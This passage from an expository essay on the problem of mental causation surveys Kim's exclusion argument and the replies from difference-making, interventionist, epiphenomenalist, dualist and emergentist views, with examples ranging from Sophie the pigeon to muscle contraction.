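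The same could be true of the woman at the kerb. Her brain might have been so delicately balanced that if it hadn't been in N1, it would have been in N5, and she wouldn't have wanted a taxi. N1 would then make a difference to her waving, even though N2, N3 and N4 would each have made her wave. Yablo had noticed this problem in 1992. In his example, Socrates is so sloppy that if he hadn't guzzled the hemlock, he wouldn't have drunk it. His death therefore depended on his guzzling, even though drinking the hemlock in any way would have killed him.

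Jäger also complains that List and Menzies don't say how similar a situation has to be to the actual one to count. If only the actual situation counted, everything present in it would meet the condition about presence, because the woman did wave for a taxi. List and Menzies therefore include some other situations, and the results depend on how many. If they include very few, her intention to wave at something may count as a cause of her waving for a taxi. If they include more, it doesn't, because she might have waved at a friend. If they include too many, even her intention to wave for a taxi doesn't count as a cause, because in one of these situations a friend distracts her before she can raise her arm.

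Ordinary judgments about "if" don't seem to settle how many to include. In Jäger's example, Anna bets Beth that if she flicks a switch, the light will come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay by pointing out that the bulb was loose and the light very nearly stayed off. List and Menzies could answer that causal claims have to be more robust than bets, as the example of Lewis's reference suggests, but they would still have to say how robust.

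Jäger's own account replaces the two conditions with improved versions of Yablo's. A cause must be required for its effect. To test whether being crimson was required, we ask whether Sophie would have pecked if the target had been red but not crimson. It doesn't matter that the box contained no other red disk. She would have, so being crimson wasn't required. A cause must also be enough for its effect, which means that nothing more specific was required.

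Jäger excludes artificial combinations of properties from the test for being required. Suppose Sophie also pecks at anything with a worm on it, and take the combined property of being red or having a worm attached. A target that has this property but isn't red must have a worm on it, so she still pecks. Without the restriction, being red would therefore turn out not to be required. Nonreductive physicalists then have to deny that pain is an artificial combination of brain states. Jäger thinks they can, because being in pain seems at least as natural a property as being in any one of the very detailed neural states that might realize it.

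On this account, the exclusion principle is true of difference-making causes. If the woman's intention is enough for her to wave, nothing more specific is required. The brain state N1 is more specific, so it isn't required and therefore isn't a cause. We could then accept Kim's principle and reject his conclusion, because the principle excludes the brain state rather than the intention. The drawback is that a cause must include many conditions. For Sophie to peck, the target must be red, but she must also be able to move, the target must be within reach and there must be enough light. Jäger accepts this and calls all these conditions together the whole cause, of which the red colour is one part.

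### Changing a mental state by intervention

While List and Menzies ask what would have happened if things had been different, James Woodward, in his 2003 book on causal explanation, asks what would happen if someone intervened to change them. On his view, interventionism, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of X that can affect Y only by way of X. To test whether a barometer causes storms, for example, we can push its needle down by hand and see whether a storm follows. Waiting for the needle to fall by itself would not test this, because low pressure may be responsible for both the fall and the storm.

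More things count as causes on Woodward's account than on List and Menzies's. Changing a target from scarlet to cyan would stop Sophie from pecking, so its being scarlet and its being red are both causes of the pecking. Similarly, the woman's intention and the exact state of her brain can both be causes of her waving, and neither has to exclude the other.

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that Woodward's own rules make mental states powerless. To find out whether one thing contributes to another, interventionists often have to hold other things fixed. Birth control pills, for instance, may make thrombosis more likely but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis, so their overall effect might be nil. To detect the harm, we have to compare women who are not pregnant. If we apply this rule to the woman at the kerb, we have to change her intention while holding fixed the brain state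 on which it depends. That is impossible, because her intention can't change unless her brain does, so it seems that her intention doesn't contribute to anything.

Woodward replied with an example about cholesterol. If we ignore the other fats that laboratories count, total cholesterol is the sum of the high-density and low-density kinds. Someone with a total of 200 and high-density cholesterol of 50 must have low-density cholesterol of 150, and nobody could change that figure while holding the other two fixed. By Baumgartner's reasoning, low-density cholesterol couldn't contribute to heart disease, which is absurd. The mistake was to put all three in the same model. Woodward's rule of independent fixability requires that it be possible to set each variable in a model to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. An intention and the brain state that realizes it break this rule,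 so we have to test them separately.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, thinks that exclusion arguments depend on holding the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its realizer at the same time, and that this doesn't make the realizer a confounder. If the patients who take a drug in a trial are younger than the others, age is a confounder, because they might have recovered without the drug. We can separate the drug from age by giving it to older people, but we can't separate an intention from everything that realizes it.

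This shows that Baumgartner's test is unfair, but not that the intention contributes anything of its own. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, notes that some dualists can use the same defence. Suppose that intentions are not physical, but that laws of nature tie each one to a brain state. It would still be impossible to change the intention while holding the brain state fixed, so the intention would still pass Woodward's test. This will not reassure someone who suspects that mental states merely accompany the real causes. Woodward can answer that passing the test is all there is to being a cause, but anyone who thinks that causes must produce their effects denies this.

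### When a mental state has a definite effect

The cholesterol example raises another difficulty. It isn't clear how raising someone's total cholesterol would affect their heart, because more low-density cholesterol is bad for the heart but more high-density cholesterol is not. According to *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, setting a higher-level variable has a determinate effect only if every lower-level way of setting it gives the effect the same probability.

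Suppose that the woman waves with a probability of 0.9 if her brain is in N1, N2 or N3, but only 0.3 if it is in N4. In N5 and N6 she never waves. If a scientist could give her the intention to hail a taxi, the probability that she would wave would be 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which state the scientist produced. If the four states are equally likely, the average is:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.75

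But she has no state in which the probability is 0.75. That figure is an average that depends on the mix of states. If N4 occurred only once in a hundred times, the average would be 0.894. So her intention has no definite effect on her waving, although it makes a difference whichever state realizes it, because even 0.3 is above zero. This hardly matters for everyday predictions as long as the mix is stable, but it would matter to a surgeon whose operation made N4 more common.

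*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* uses this idea to choose the best variable for explaining an effect. The rule comes from a machine-learning method for finding which feature of an image, such as a red traffic light, makes a self-driving car stop. We group lower-level states together if and only if they give the effect the same probability. If all four of the woman's states led to waving with a probability of 0.9, there would be two groups: the states in which she intends to hail a taxi and the states in which she doesn't. If N4 leads to waving with a probability of only 0.3, there are three groups, and everyday talk about intentions treats two of them as one. N4 may be a half-hearted intention, in which case psychologists could describe the difference. Or it may be a quirk of her nerves that has no psychological description, in which case the best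 explanation of her waving would be partly neural.

Laura Franklin-Hall has asked why we should prefer general variables. A target's being scarlet rather than cyan accounts for Sophie's pecking just as reliably as its being red rather than some other colour. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers that the general claim is more informative when the effect is definite. If we know that Sophie pecks at red things and nothing else, we can work out what she will do with scarlet, cyan, crimson and lime. If we know only about scarlet and cyan, we can't say what she would do with crimson. This is a good reason to explain the woman's waving by her intention rather than by N1, but it concerns what is useful to know, and Kim could accept it.

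### Networks and functional states

Alexander Gebharter revived the exclusion argument in 2017 using causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each outcome. An arrow should be removed from such a network if removing it loses no information about the probabilities. Gebharter argued that the dependence of mental states on physical ones behaves formally like causation, so he represented it with an arrow too. Once we know which of the six states the woman's brain is in, learning that she intends to hail a taxi doesn't help us predict whether she will wave. The arrow from her intention to her waving should therefore be removed.

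Reuben Stern and Benjamin Eva have replied that Gebharter had no good reason to assume that networks of this kind show what is causally relevant when one variable guarantees another, and they proposed a way of using networks for systems with several levels. Gebharter's argument has another problem. If N1, N2, N3 and N4 all lead to waving with a probability of 0.9, then once we know that the woman intends to hail a taxi, learning that she is in N2 tells us nothing more either. We could remove either arrow, and the probabilities give us no reason to choose one over the other. Knowing her brain state tells us more than knowing her intention only when N4 leads to waving with a probability of 0.3. So Gebharter's argument is strongest when the intention has no definite effect, and gives no reason to favour the brain otherwise.

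Rellihan argues that role functionalism, a popular kind of nonreductive physicalism, fails even on Woodward's terms. Role functionalists define pain by its causal role, which includes making people wince, much as Kim did. But Kim identified pain with the physical state that plays this role, while role functionalists identify it with the property of having a state that plays it, a property that a person and an octopus could share.

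Woodward requires causes to be distinct from their effects, and he tests this by independent fixability, which means that each can be set independently of the other. The firing of certain nerve fibres is distinct from a wince. But on the functionalist view, the firing isn't enough for pain, because the fibres must also be connected so that they make people wince. Rellihan concludes that pain, so defined, isn't distinct enough from its typical effects to cause them.

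Woodward also proposes a condition called conditional irrelevance, which requires that, given the value of the higher-level variable, further differences between its realizers don't affect the outcome. The temperature of a gas seems to meet it, because molecules can move in countless ways at the same average energy and exert the same pressure. An intention fails it in the taxi example if N4 has a probability of 0.3. Rellihan thinks functional states generally fail it, because one of the connections that make up a causal role can usually break while the others keep working. Two people might then both count as wanting a taxi even though the link between desire and arm was broken in one of them. Properties that fail this condition may still be causes in Woodward's permissive sense, but they would contribute nothing beyond what their realizers do.

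The argument about distinctness seems strongest for states defined by a single effect, such as solubility. It seems weaker for desires, because a woman can want a taxi but keep her arm down because she is carrying shopping, and she can raise her arm without wanting one. The argument from broken connections is harder to answer, because it also applies to states with many typical effects. A role functionalist could say that the woman with the broken link doesn't have quite the same desire as everyone else, but if every difference in wiring makes a different desire, very few people will ever share one.

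## The views that mental states have no physical effects, or that physical causes are incomplete

Someone who accepts the exclusion principle but doesn't think the mind is physical seems to have to say either that mental states have no physical effects or that some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause. On the first view, epiphenomenalism, brain events cause mental states but mental states cause nothing physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), the main argument for it is from causal completeness. That argument appeals only to people who already believe the mind isn't physical on other grounds, because it doesn't show this itself.

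### Huxley's steam whistle

The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley gave the view its best-known comparison in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He thought that an animal's consciousness is a by-product of the working of its body and affects that working no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive's machinery. On this view, when a greyhound chases a hare, light from the hare acts on the dog's eyes and brain, which sets its legs moving and also gives it a desire to catch the hare. Huxley believed the same of people, whom he called "conscious automata". William James rejected the theory in *Are We Automata?* (1879), where he described it as making feeling like a shadow, which has no effect on the steps of the traveller it accompanies.

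Huxley's evidence was that complicated behaviour can apparently occur without consciousness. A frog without the front part of its brain still hops and swims, and it croaks whenever someone strokes its back. He also described a former sergeant who had strange spells lasting 15 to 30 hours. During them he showed no pain when a doctor stuck pins in him, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he began a letter on a pile of ten sheets, and someone kept pulling away the top sheet as he wrote, until the sheet in front of him had only his signature on it. He then went through the motions of rereading the letter, and made corrections on the blank page where the missing words would have been.

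Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if he was, the case shows only that such behaviour is possible without consciousness. The sergeant also didn't behave quite as he did when he was well. He drank a tumbler of vinegar without grimacing, which people who are awake don't usually do. Huxley would have attributed this to the state of the man's brain, but the case doesn't rule out that consciousness normally affects behaviour.

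### Jackson's narrower claim

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, defended a more limited view, which concerns only qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the way red looks. He first argued that qualia are not physical. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that what she learns is a non-physical fact. He then argued that qualia could make no difference to the physical world.

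One could accept Kim's reduction of beliefs and desires to brain states and be an epiphenomenalist only about qualia. A woman's desire for a taxi would then make her raise her arm, but the painfulness of a burn wouldn't make her pull her hand away.

Exempting beliefs creates a problem, because people have beliefs about their own pains. If the pain caused the woman to believe that she was in pain, and this belief caused her to cry out, then the pain would have a physical effect after all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So an epiphenomenalist who exempts beliefs has to deny that pains cause people to believe they are in pain. Jackson thought that qualia might affect other mental states, since otherwise it is hard to see how we become aware of them. But Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, observes that this is consistent with epiphenomenalism only if those other mental states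 never lead to anything physical. In that case, the woman's awareness of her pain could never cause her to mention it.

Many people find it obvious that pain makes us pull away. Jackson replied that we can be wrong about such things. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and then the image of John Wayne's head jerks back. The projector and the film cause both movements, and the first doesn't cause the second. Similarly, a brain event might cause both the pain and the withdrawal of the hand. People who touch a hot stove sometimes pull away before they feel anything, so withdrawal doesn't always need pain, though pain might still cause it in other cases.

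An experiment can sometimes distinguish a cause from a side effect. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober give the example of mice with long tails, whose offspring also have long tails. Cutting off the parents' tails makes no difference to the offspring, so the cause must be the parents' genes. Nobody can test pain in this way if the laws of nature tie its hurtfulness to a brain state. Neuroscience could still provide evidence against epiphenomenalism. If certain nerve cells fired when people were in pain, although the physical conditions for firing were absent, it would be reasonable to attribute the firing to the pain. A complete physical account of how a burn leads to a cry would fit equally well with epiphenomenalism and with the view that the pain is one of the brain states along the way.

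### Why feelings would have evolved

Natural selection favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, so it seems unlikely to have produced feelings that do nothing. Jackson replied that useless or even harmful traits can evolve along with useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a coat warm enough for the Arctic had to be heavy, and the warmth helped the bear more than the weight hurt it. Qualia may likewise be by-products of brain processes that helped our ancestors survive.

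The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we know why a warm coat has to be heavy but have little idea why a useful brain has to come with a mind. It compares epiphenomenalists to a company that claims to ignore religion when hiring, although all its employees have the same one. This certainly needs explaining, but anyone who thinks that feelings aren't physical has to accept that some brain processes produce them, whether or not the feelings then have any effects.

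William James had a better version of the objection. Things that are good for us generally feel pleasant, and things that harm us generally feel unpleasant. If feelings had no effects, being burned might have felt pleasant and eating painful, and we would have behaved exactly as we do now. Natural selection couldn't have corrected this mismatch, because it would have made no difference to anyone's survival. So epiphenomenalists seem to have to treat the actual match between what feels good and what is good for us as an extraordinary coincidence.

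The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that Robinson has developed. Some brain events belong to sensory systems, and others to a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Since both kinds affect behaviour, natural selection can ensure that useful things, such as food, usually set off reward events. On this reply, "pleasure" refers to whatever reward events produce in consciousness, so it is no coincidence that useful things bring pleasure.

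The first part of this reply is plausible, but the second seems to be about the meaning of the word "pleasure". If reward events had produced what we now call agony, "pleasure" would have meant agony, and we could still ask why reward feels good. Dualists who think that feelings move our bodies have a related problem, since they must explain why agony drives us away from things rather than towards them. They can at least say that agony drives us away by its nature, which epiphenomenalists can't say because they think agony has no effect on behaviour.

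### Whether an epiphenomenalist can know that she is in pain

According to the self-stultification objection, if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know it. If an epiphenomenalist says "I am in terrible pain", then on her own view the pain didn't cause her to say this, so it seems that she would have said it even if she had felt nothing. Her report would then be worthless as evidence, even to her. Creatures with brains like ours but no experiences would also defend epiphenomenalism in the same words.

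Epiphenomenalists can reply that a person who says she is in pain wouldn't have said so if she hadn't been. The brain event that led to her words also caused the pain, so in normal conditions neither occurs without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that her words convey knowledge because of this connection, whether or not the pain helped to cause them. Sailors can likewise predict a storm from a falling barometer, even though the storm doesn't cause the barometer to fall. But sailors learned to trust barometers by watching storms arrive. To check whether people's beliefs about pain are reliable, we would have to rely on more beliefs about pain, and according to epiphenomenalism no pain ever led anyone to say or write down any of them.

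Jackson eventually changed his mind for a reason like this. In 1982 he had considered how an epiphenomenalist could know about other people's pains. If *The Times* reports that Spurs won, a reader can infer that *The Telegraph* does too, even though neither paper copied the other, because the match caused both reports. Likewise, we can infer from someone's behaviour that certain events in her brain caused it, and from those events that she is in pain. But in *Postscript on Qualia* Jackson accepts that we know such reports have a common cause only because newspapers affect us. He now thinks that we shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. When Mary first sees red, purely physical causes explain why she comes to think she knows what it is like. Her thinking so therefore gives her no reason to believe in anything that isn't physical, and Jackson concludes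 that the argument about Mary fails.

David Chalmers denies that knowing about an experience requires the experience to cause anything. In his view, the experience is part of the belief about it, and simply having the experience justifies the belief. If he is right, an epiphenomenalist can know that she is in pain. But if epiphenomenalism is true, she doesn't say so because it hurts, since the events in her brain account for her words by themselves.

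Even if an epiphenomenalist knows what she feels now, she may not be able to know that her theory is true. The theory requires laws that connect kinds of brain event with kinds of feeling, and Michael Pauen asked in 2006 what evidence anyone could have for them. She would have to remember what she felt on earlier occasions, but her memories would seem the same if she had felt nothing. Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like asking her to prove that she isn't a brain in a vat, which nobody demands of physicists. However, if chairs exist, we can explain how we know about them, since they affect our eyes. If epiphenomenalism is true, past feelings have left no trace in the brain, so it is much less clear how we could explain our knowledge of them.

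Epiphenomenalists who hold that desires have no physical effects must also answer Davidson, who argued that when a person has several reasons for an action, the one she acted on is the one that caused it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests they can say instead that she acted on the reason produced by the same brain event that caused her action. For example, a woman might want both to stop a taxi and to ease her shoulder, but raise her arm only to stop the taxi. On this account, the taxi was her reason because the brain event that raised her arm also produced her desire to stop it. This works only if a different brain event produced her desire to ease her shoulder, and nothing guarantees that.

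### Thoughts that cause only other thoughts

Autonomists also deny that mental states cause movements, but they think that mental states cause one another. In an example from Moore's *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, Marvin's belief that his gecko has died causes his sadness, but his tears have an entirely physical cause.

Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu reached this view using a test much like List and Menzies's. Suppose Marvin has a certain belief and is sad, and an exact brain state realizes his sadness. If he had the belief, he would be sad, and if he lacked it, he wouldn't be, so by this test the belief causes the sadness. But if he had the belief, a slightly different brain state might have realized his sadness, so the belief doesn't cause the exact brain state that did.

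The main objection, which Kim makes in discussing Jonathan Edwards, is that since P\* guarantees that Marvin is sad, it is unclear what his belief contributed. Similarly, each frame of a Bugs Bunny cartoon shows the rabbit because of the lines on that frame, not because of the rabbit in the frame before. An autonomist can reply that P\* doesn't cause the sadness, so nothing competes with the belief as its cause. But then it is hard to see why physical causes should exclude mental causes of the tears, and that exclusion was the reason for adopting the view. If researchers varied how the brain realized a belief and found that the same emotion followed each time, that would support the autonomists' claim that the sadness depends on the belief. This wouldn't answer Kim, though, who never denied that the two go together. Moore notes that Zhong later gave up causal completeness and accepted that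 mental states have physical effects.

### Descartes, Elizabeth and the conservation of energy

Descartes thought that the mind moves the body by slightly changing the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Princess Elizabeth asked how a mind that takes up no space could push the gland without contact. Nolan (2023), in *Efficient Explanations*, distinguishes this problem of interaction, which is about how a mental cause could connect with a physical effect at all, from Kim's problem of exclusion.

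Elizabeth's version of the problem no longer looks so serious. A magnet moves a pin without touching it, and if Hume was right that anything could in principle cause anything, we can't tell just from the nature of souls and glands that a soul couldn't move a gland. Kim raised a harder problem. If souls are nowhere in space, it is unclear what connects a woman's soul with her own arm rather than with the arm of the man next to her. Distance can explain why a magnet moves one pin and not another, but no soul is nearer to one body than to another. Descartes could say without contradiction that it is a basic fact that each soul goes with a certain body, but this explains very little.

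The other traditional objection is that a soul that moved matter would break a conservation law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an early version to Henry More, who objected that such a soul would increase the amount of motion in the universe. In modern terms, the soul would have to create energy.

Dualists reply that energy stays constant only in a closed system, one that nothing outside acts on or exchanges energy with. A cup of tea loses heat as it cools, and nobody thinks this violates a law. For a system that isn't closed, the rule is:

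change in stored energy = energy in − energy out

If a soul adds energy to a brain, the brain isn't a closed system, and the energy balances as long as we count the soul's contribution. Anyone who objects that souls can't contribute energy is assuming that only physical things can, which a dualist denies.

This reply is logically correct, because the conservation of energy doesn't by itself show that nothing nonphysical acts on the brain. But it also commits the dualist to a claim that we could test, at least in principle. If souls add energy, careful measurements should find more energy in the brain than physical sources can account for, perhaps in particular cells just before someone moves. Whole brains seem to obey the usual laws, but that isn't conclusive, because the added energy might be tiny if the soul only had to set off a few cells. If researchers accounted for all the energy in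 the relevant cells from physical sources, though, that would be strong evidence against this version of dualism.

A dualist could instead say that the mind adds no energy and only influences which of several physically possible outcomes occurs. Suppose the physical conditions gave a nerve cell a 50% chance of firing. If it fired 70% of the time when people wanted to raise their arms, and nothing physical explained the difference, that would be good evidence for such an influence. If it still fired half the time, the mind would apparently make no difference to whether it fired. So this proposal may be consistent with the conservation of energy, but it contradicts the probabilistic version of causal completeness.

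### Gibb's proposal

Sophie Gibb offers a way to be a dualist without giving up causal completeness. She thinks that mental events affect the body by what philosophers call double prevention, which Buckareff and Hawkins explain in *Emergent Mental Properties are Not Just Double-Preventers* with a case of poisoning. Someone swallows poison and then takes an antidote, but he also drinks something that neutralizes the antidote, and he dies. The poison killed him, and the drink only stopped the antidote from stopping the poison.

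In her main example, Fred is sitting uncomfortably with a cat asleep on his lap. He wants to move, but he also wants the cat to stay. With some details that Buckareff and Hawkins add, the sequence is:

1. A brain event, n0, causes another brain event, n1, and also causes Fred's desire to move, m1, and his desire to keep the cat on his lap, m2.
2. n1 causes n2, a brain event that is enough to make him move.
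3. m2 would prevent n2 from making him move if nothing interfered.
4. m1 is stronger than m2 and prevents it from doing so.
5. n2 causes Fred to move, b1, and the cat jumps off.

Fred's movement has a complete physical cause, because one neural event caused another, which caused the movement. But his desire to move also mattered, since without it his desire to keep the cat would have stopped him from moving. Gibb adds that nothing violates a conservation law, because the desire to keep the cat never actually interferes with his brain.

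Kim Davies objects that this depends on an unbelievable harmony. Fred's desire to keep the cat has the power to interrupt a chain of physical causes, but a stronger desire always prevents it from doing so. Buckareff and Hawkins reply that this isn't luck, since n0 produces both desires and determines which is stronger. If m2 had been the stronger, they say, the events in Fred's brain would have been different too. That explains the harmony but makes the power very mysterious. When Fred moves, m2 does nothing to his brain, and when he stays still, his brain is in a state that would have kept him still anyway. It is hard to see why we should believe in a power that is never exercised.

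The proposal also doesn't cover the simplest actions. If a woman wants to hail a taxi and has no desire to keep her arm down, nothing needs to be prevented, and Gibb accepts that the desire then does nothing. Buckareff and Hawkins suggest that it still matters, because it would have overcome a contrary desire if there had been one. But we don't say that a spare tyre helped to get a car home just because it would have mattered if there had been a puncture. Buckareff and Hawkins agree that their answer isn't satisfying, and they add that desires also give structure to what the body does. Other critics deny that double prevention is causation, though muscles themselves may contract through double prevention.

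Gibb's view is compatible with a complete physical account of Fred's movement, so finding such an account wouldn't refute it. But discoveries about how people hold back from acting could count against it. If nerve cells alone stop movements, then m2 isn't needed to stop one, and m1 has nothing to prevent. If a conflicting desire stopped a movement while every physical condition for the movement remained in place, that would be evidence that desires have the power she describes. It would also show that physical causes are incomplete, a conclusion she hoped to avoid.

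### Emergentism

Emergentists hold that when matter is organized in certain ways, the whole acquires new powers. Everyone accepts this in one sense. A bridge can carry a lorry that would crush any of its girders, but an engineer can work out the bridge's strength from the girders and how they fit together, so that strength is compatible with causal completeness. Strong emergentists think that some wholes, such as living brains, have powers that nobody could work out in this way, even with complete knowledge of the parts.

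Gibb is an emergentist in this sense, but most strong emergentists allow mental states to affect the brain directly. They don't need a separate soul, so they can answer Kim's question about which body a mind moves by saying that it moves the one whose organization produced it. Like the mental forces that Helmholtz's law left possible, the new power needn't violate the conservation of energy. But strong emergentists have to say that some nerve cells in a conscious brain behave differently than we would expect from the physical laws governing their parts.

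This makes strong emergentism easier to test than epiphenomenalism, at least in principle. Scientists could study how nerve cells respond to one another in small groups, and use the results to predict how the same cells would fire in a whole brain. If the predictions kept failing in the same way, and only when the person was conscious, that would support emergentism, provided the scientists had ruled out ordinary influences such as hormones and electrical fields. If the predictions were right, there would be no need to posit new powers. Nobody can yet do the calculation for a whole human brain, so a failure now might just mean that the model was too simple.

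Emergentists have mistaken a gap in knowledge for a new power before. In the 1920s C. D. Broad thought chemistry provided good examples of emergence, because nobody could deduce a compound's behaviour from what was known about its elements. Within a few years physicists had used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond. Brains may be different, but emergentists need more evidence for this than the fact that nobody can yet explain how brains produce thoughts.

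## Whether a cause must produce its effect or only make a difference to it

Kim's exclusion argument looks strong if a cause has to produce its effect, as a bowling ball knocks over a pin, but much weaker if a cause only has to make a difference to its effect. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, points out that an effect typically depends on several things in this way. A match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it, or if there had been no oxygen. Whether a woman's arm rises could likewise depend on both her desire for a taxi and the state of her brain.

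For Kim's principle to yield exclusion, a sufficient cause must do more than guarantee its effect, as Corry shows with an example from physics. A beam of particles passing through an uneven magnetic field splits in two if the particles have a property called spin ½. The only particles with a rest mass of 0.511 MeV are electrons and positrons, which all have spin ½, so having that mass also guarantees that the beam will split. Neither condition excludes the other, and nobody would say that the splitting is caused twice over.

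### Production and dependence

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that "cause" stands for two different relations. One is dependence, in which the effect wouldn't have occurred without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps to bring the effect about. Production is harder to define, but Hall thinks a continuous chain of events through space and time always connects a producer with what it produces. He also thinks that only the process between two events and the laws of nature determine whether one produces the other, so the presence of a backup cause makes no difference. On his account, an event can depend on an absence but can't be produced by one.

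Production and dependence can each occur without the other. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* describes an apprentice assassin who shoots his victim while an expert stands by in case he loses his nerve. The apprentice's shot produces the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because the expert would have fired if the apprentice hadn't. In a case that Hall discusses, heavy rain in April prevents a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain didn't produce the fire.

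Kim said that mental causation has to be production, a notion he took from Anscombe. A cause in this sense brings about its effect through a continuous physical process. According to *Kim's dilemma* (Russo 2016), Kim thought that people couldn't be agents unless their mental states produced their behaviour in this way. He also objected that theories based on dependence don't explain why the effect depends on the mental state and can't distinguish real causes from things that merely vary with the effect.

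Shadows and sounds illustrate the second complaint. When a cyclist's shadow slides along a wall, it seems that it wouldn't have reached one end if it hadn't been at the other, but its earlier position doesn't produce its later one. A worn engine knocks and then fails. It wouldn't have failed if it hadn't been knocking, but the noise didn't break it. Behaviour could depend on a desire in the same way, without the desire producing it.

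Barry Loewer, Kim's main opponent on this question, replied that dependence theories can deal with such cases. When we say that the engine wouldn't have failed if it had been quiet, we reason back from the silence to less wear, and then forward to the engine not failing. David Lewis called this backtracking, and most dependence theorists don't allow it. If we muffle the sound but leave the wear as it is, the engine still fails, so its failure doesn't depend on the knocking.

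This is a good answer about engines, but it doesn't carry over easily to desires because, as Baumgartner objected to Woodward, we can't remove the woman's desire and leave her brain as it was. Loewer answered Kim's other complaint by saying that the laws and facts of physics explain why her arm's rising depends on her desire. They may well, but Kim could accept that explanation too, since everything in it is physical.

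### Whether physics contains production

Loewer went further and denied that there is any production in fundamental physics. As Corry describes his view, causation is found only on a larger scale, although it can be traced back to what happens among particles. The laws of physics relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another. They don't specify that one part of the earlier state produced one part of the later state.

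Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, illustrate this with Newton's law relating force, mass and acceleration, f = ma. We can use the equation to work out either the force or the acceleration from the other, but we change a thing's acceleration by applying a force, and we generally can't do the reverse. To express this we would have to write something like a := f/m, where the right-hand side sets the left, but physicists don't need this one-way symbol to state their laws.

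If Loewer is right, causal completeness is doubtful. Kim needs a physical cause that produces the woman's movement and leaves no causal role for her desire, but there may be no such cause at the level where physics is supposed to be complete. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses the view that fundamental physics contains no causation to question whether the evidence supports completeness. Kim could claim instead that earlier physical states, together with the laws, determine later ones. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think this is what he meant by completeness anyway. But then the earlier physical states only guarantee the movement, and the example of the electron beam shows that one guarantee of an effect doesn't rule out another.

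A defender of production can reply that physicists do describe energy and momentum passing from one thing to another, as when the ball hits the pin. However, Russo notes that such a transfer isn't enough for causation. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy watches, some energy passes from Billy to the bottle, but his watching doesn't break it. So we need to say which transfers matter, and a natural answer is the ones that made a difference. Production might also exist among bowling balls and brains without existing among particles. But if large things can produce effects even though particles don't, it is no longer obvious that desires can't.

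### How nerves make muscles contract

Jonathan Schaffer raised a more concrete problem for production, which comes from the physiology of muscles. When the woman raises her arm, the last few steps are these:

1. A nerve impulse reaches the muscle, and the nerve releases a chemical called acetylcholine, which binds to receptors there.
2. This starts an electrical change that spreads into the muscle fibre, and stores inside the fibre release calcium.
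3. The calcium binds to a protein called troponin, and this makes another protein, tropomyosin, move. Until then, the tropomyosin was covering the places on the thin actin filaments where the thicker myosin filaments could take hold.
4. The myosin takes hold of the actin and pulls. The filaments slide past each other and the muscle shortens.

WebPath describes the first two steps, but the third is the important one for philosophers. According to iBiology, the biochemist James Spudich, working in Hugh Huxley's laboratory, used electron micrographs to show that tropomyosin lies across the binding sites. UEN's *The Cross-Bridge Cycle and Excitation-Contraction Coupling* explains that when the nerve signal stops, the muscle pumps the calcium back into its stores, tropomyosin blocks the sites again and the muscle relaxes.

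The myosin moves the filaments with its own supply of chemical energy, and the nerve signal only stops the tropomyosin from blocking the myosin. This is double prevention, as in Gibb's account of Fred and the cat, but here it occurs between a nerve and a muscle. The link between the signal and the contraction is the absence of a block, and an absence can't produce anything. If every cause has to produce its effect, nerve signals don't cause muscles to contract, and nothing that happens in the woman's brain causes her arm to rise.

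This is as much a problem for Kim as for his opponents, because he wanted to save mental causation by identifying desires with brain states. Russo concludes that Kim must give up either mental causation or the claim that causation is production. Supposing that desires reach the arm by some other route wouldn't help. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the nerve cells that control the muscles die, and patients lose voluntary control of their bodies. That would be very surprising if desires could move the body without those cells.

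Kim could reply that the tropomyosin's moving aside is a real event, not an absence, and that it fills the gap in the causal chain. But this event doesn't supply the energy for the myosin's pull. The pull only depends on it, because the myosin couldn't have taken hold without it. Kim could also say that desires produce only something earlier, such as trying to raise one's arm. Russo finds this peculiar, because our beliefs and desires would then cause us to try to bake a cake but not to bake it.

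A better reply would be to relax the definition, so that a cause must either produce its effect or physically remove whatever prevents it. Nerve signals then count as causes again, because the calcium physically shifts the tropomyosin. It seems reasonable for Kim to ask what the desire contributes, given that physical processes do all the producing and removing. But he has now accepted that dependence is enough for causation at one step in the chain, so he needs a reason why it isn't enough between the desire and the arm's movement. He can't simply assert that the desire never produces or removes anything, since the exclusion argument was supposed to prove that.

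### Whether causal power drains away

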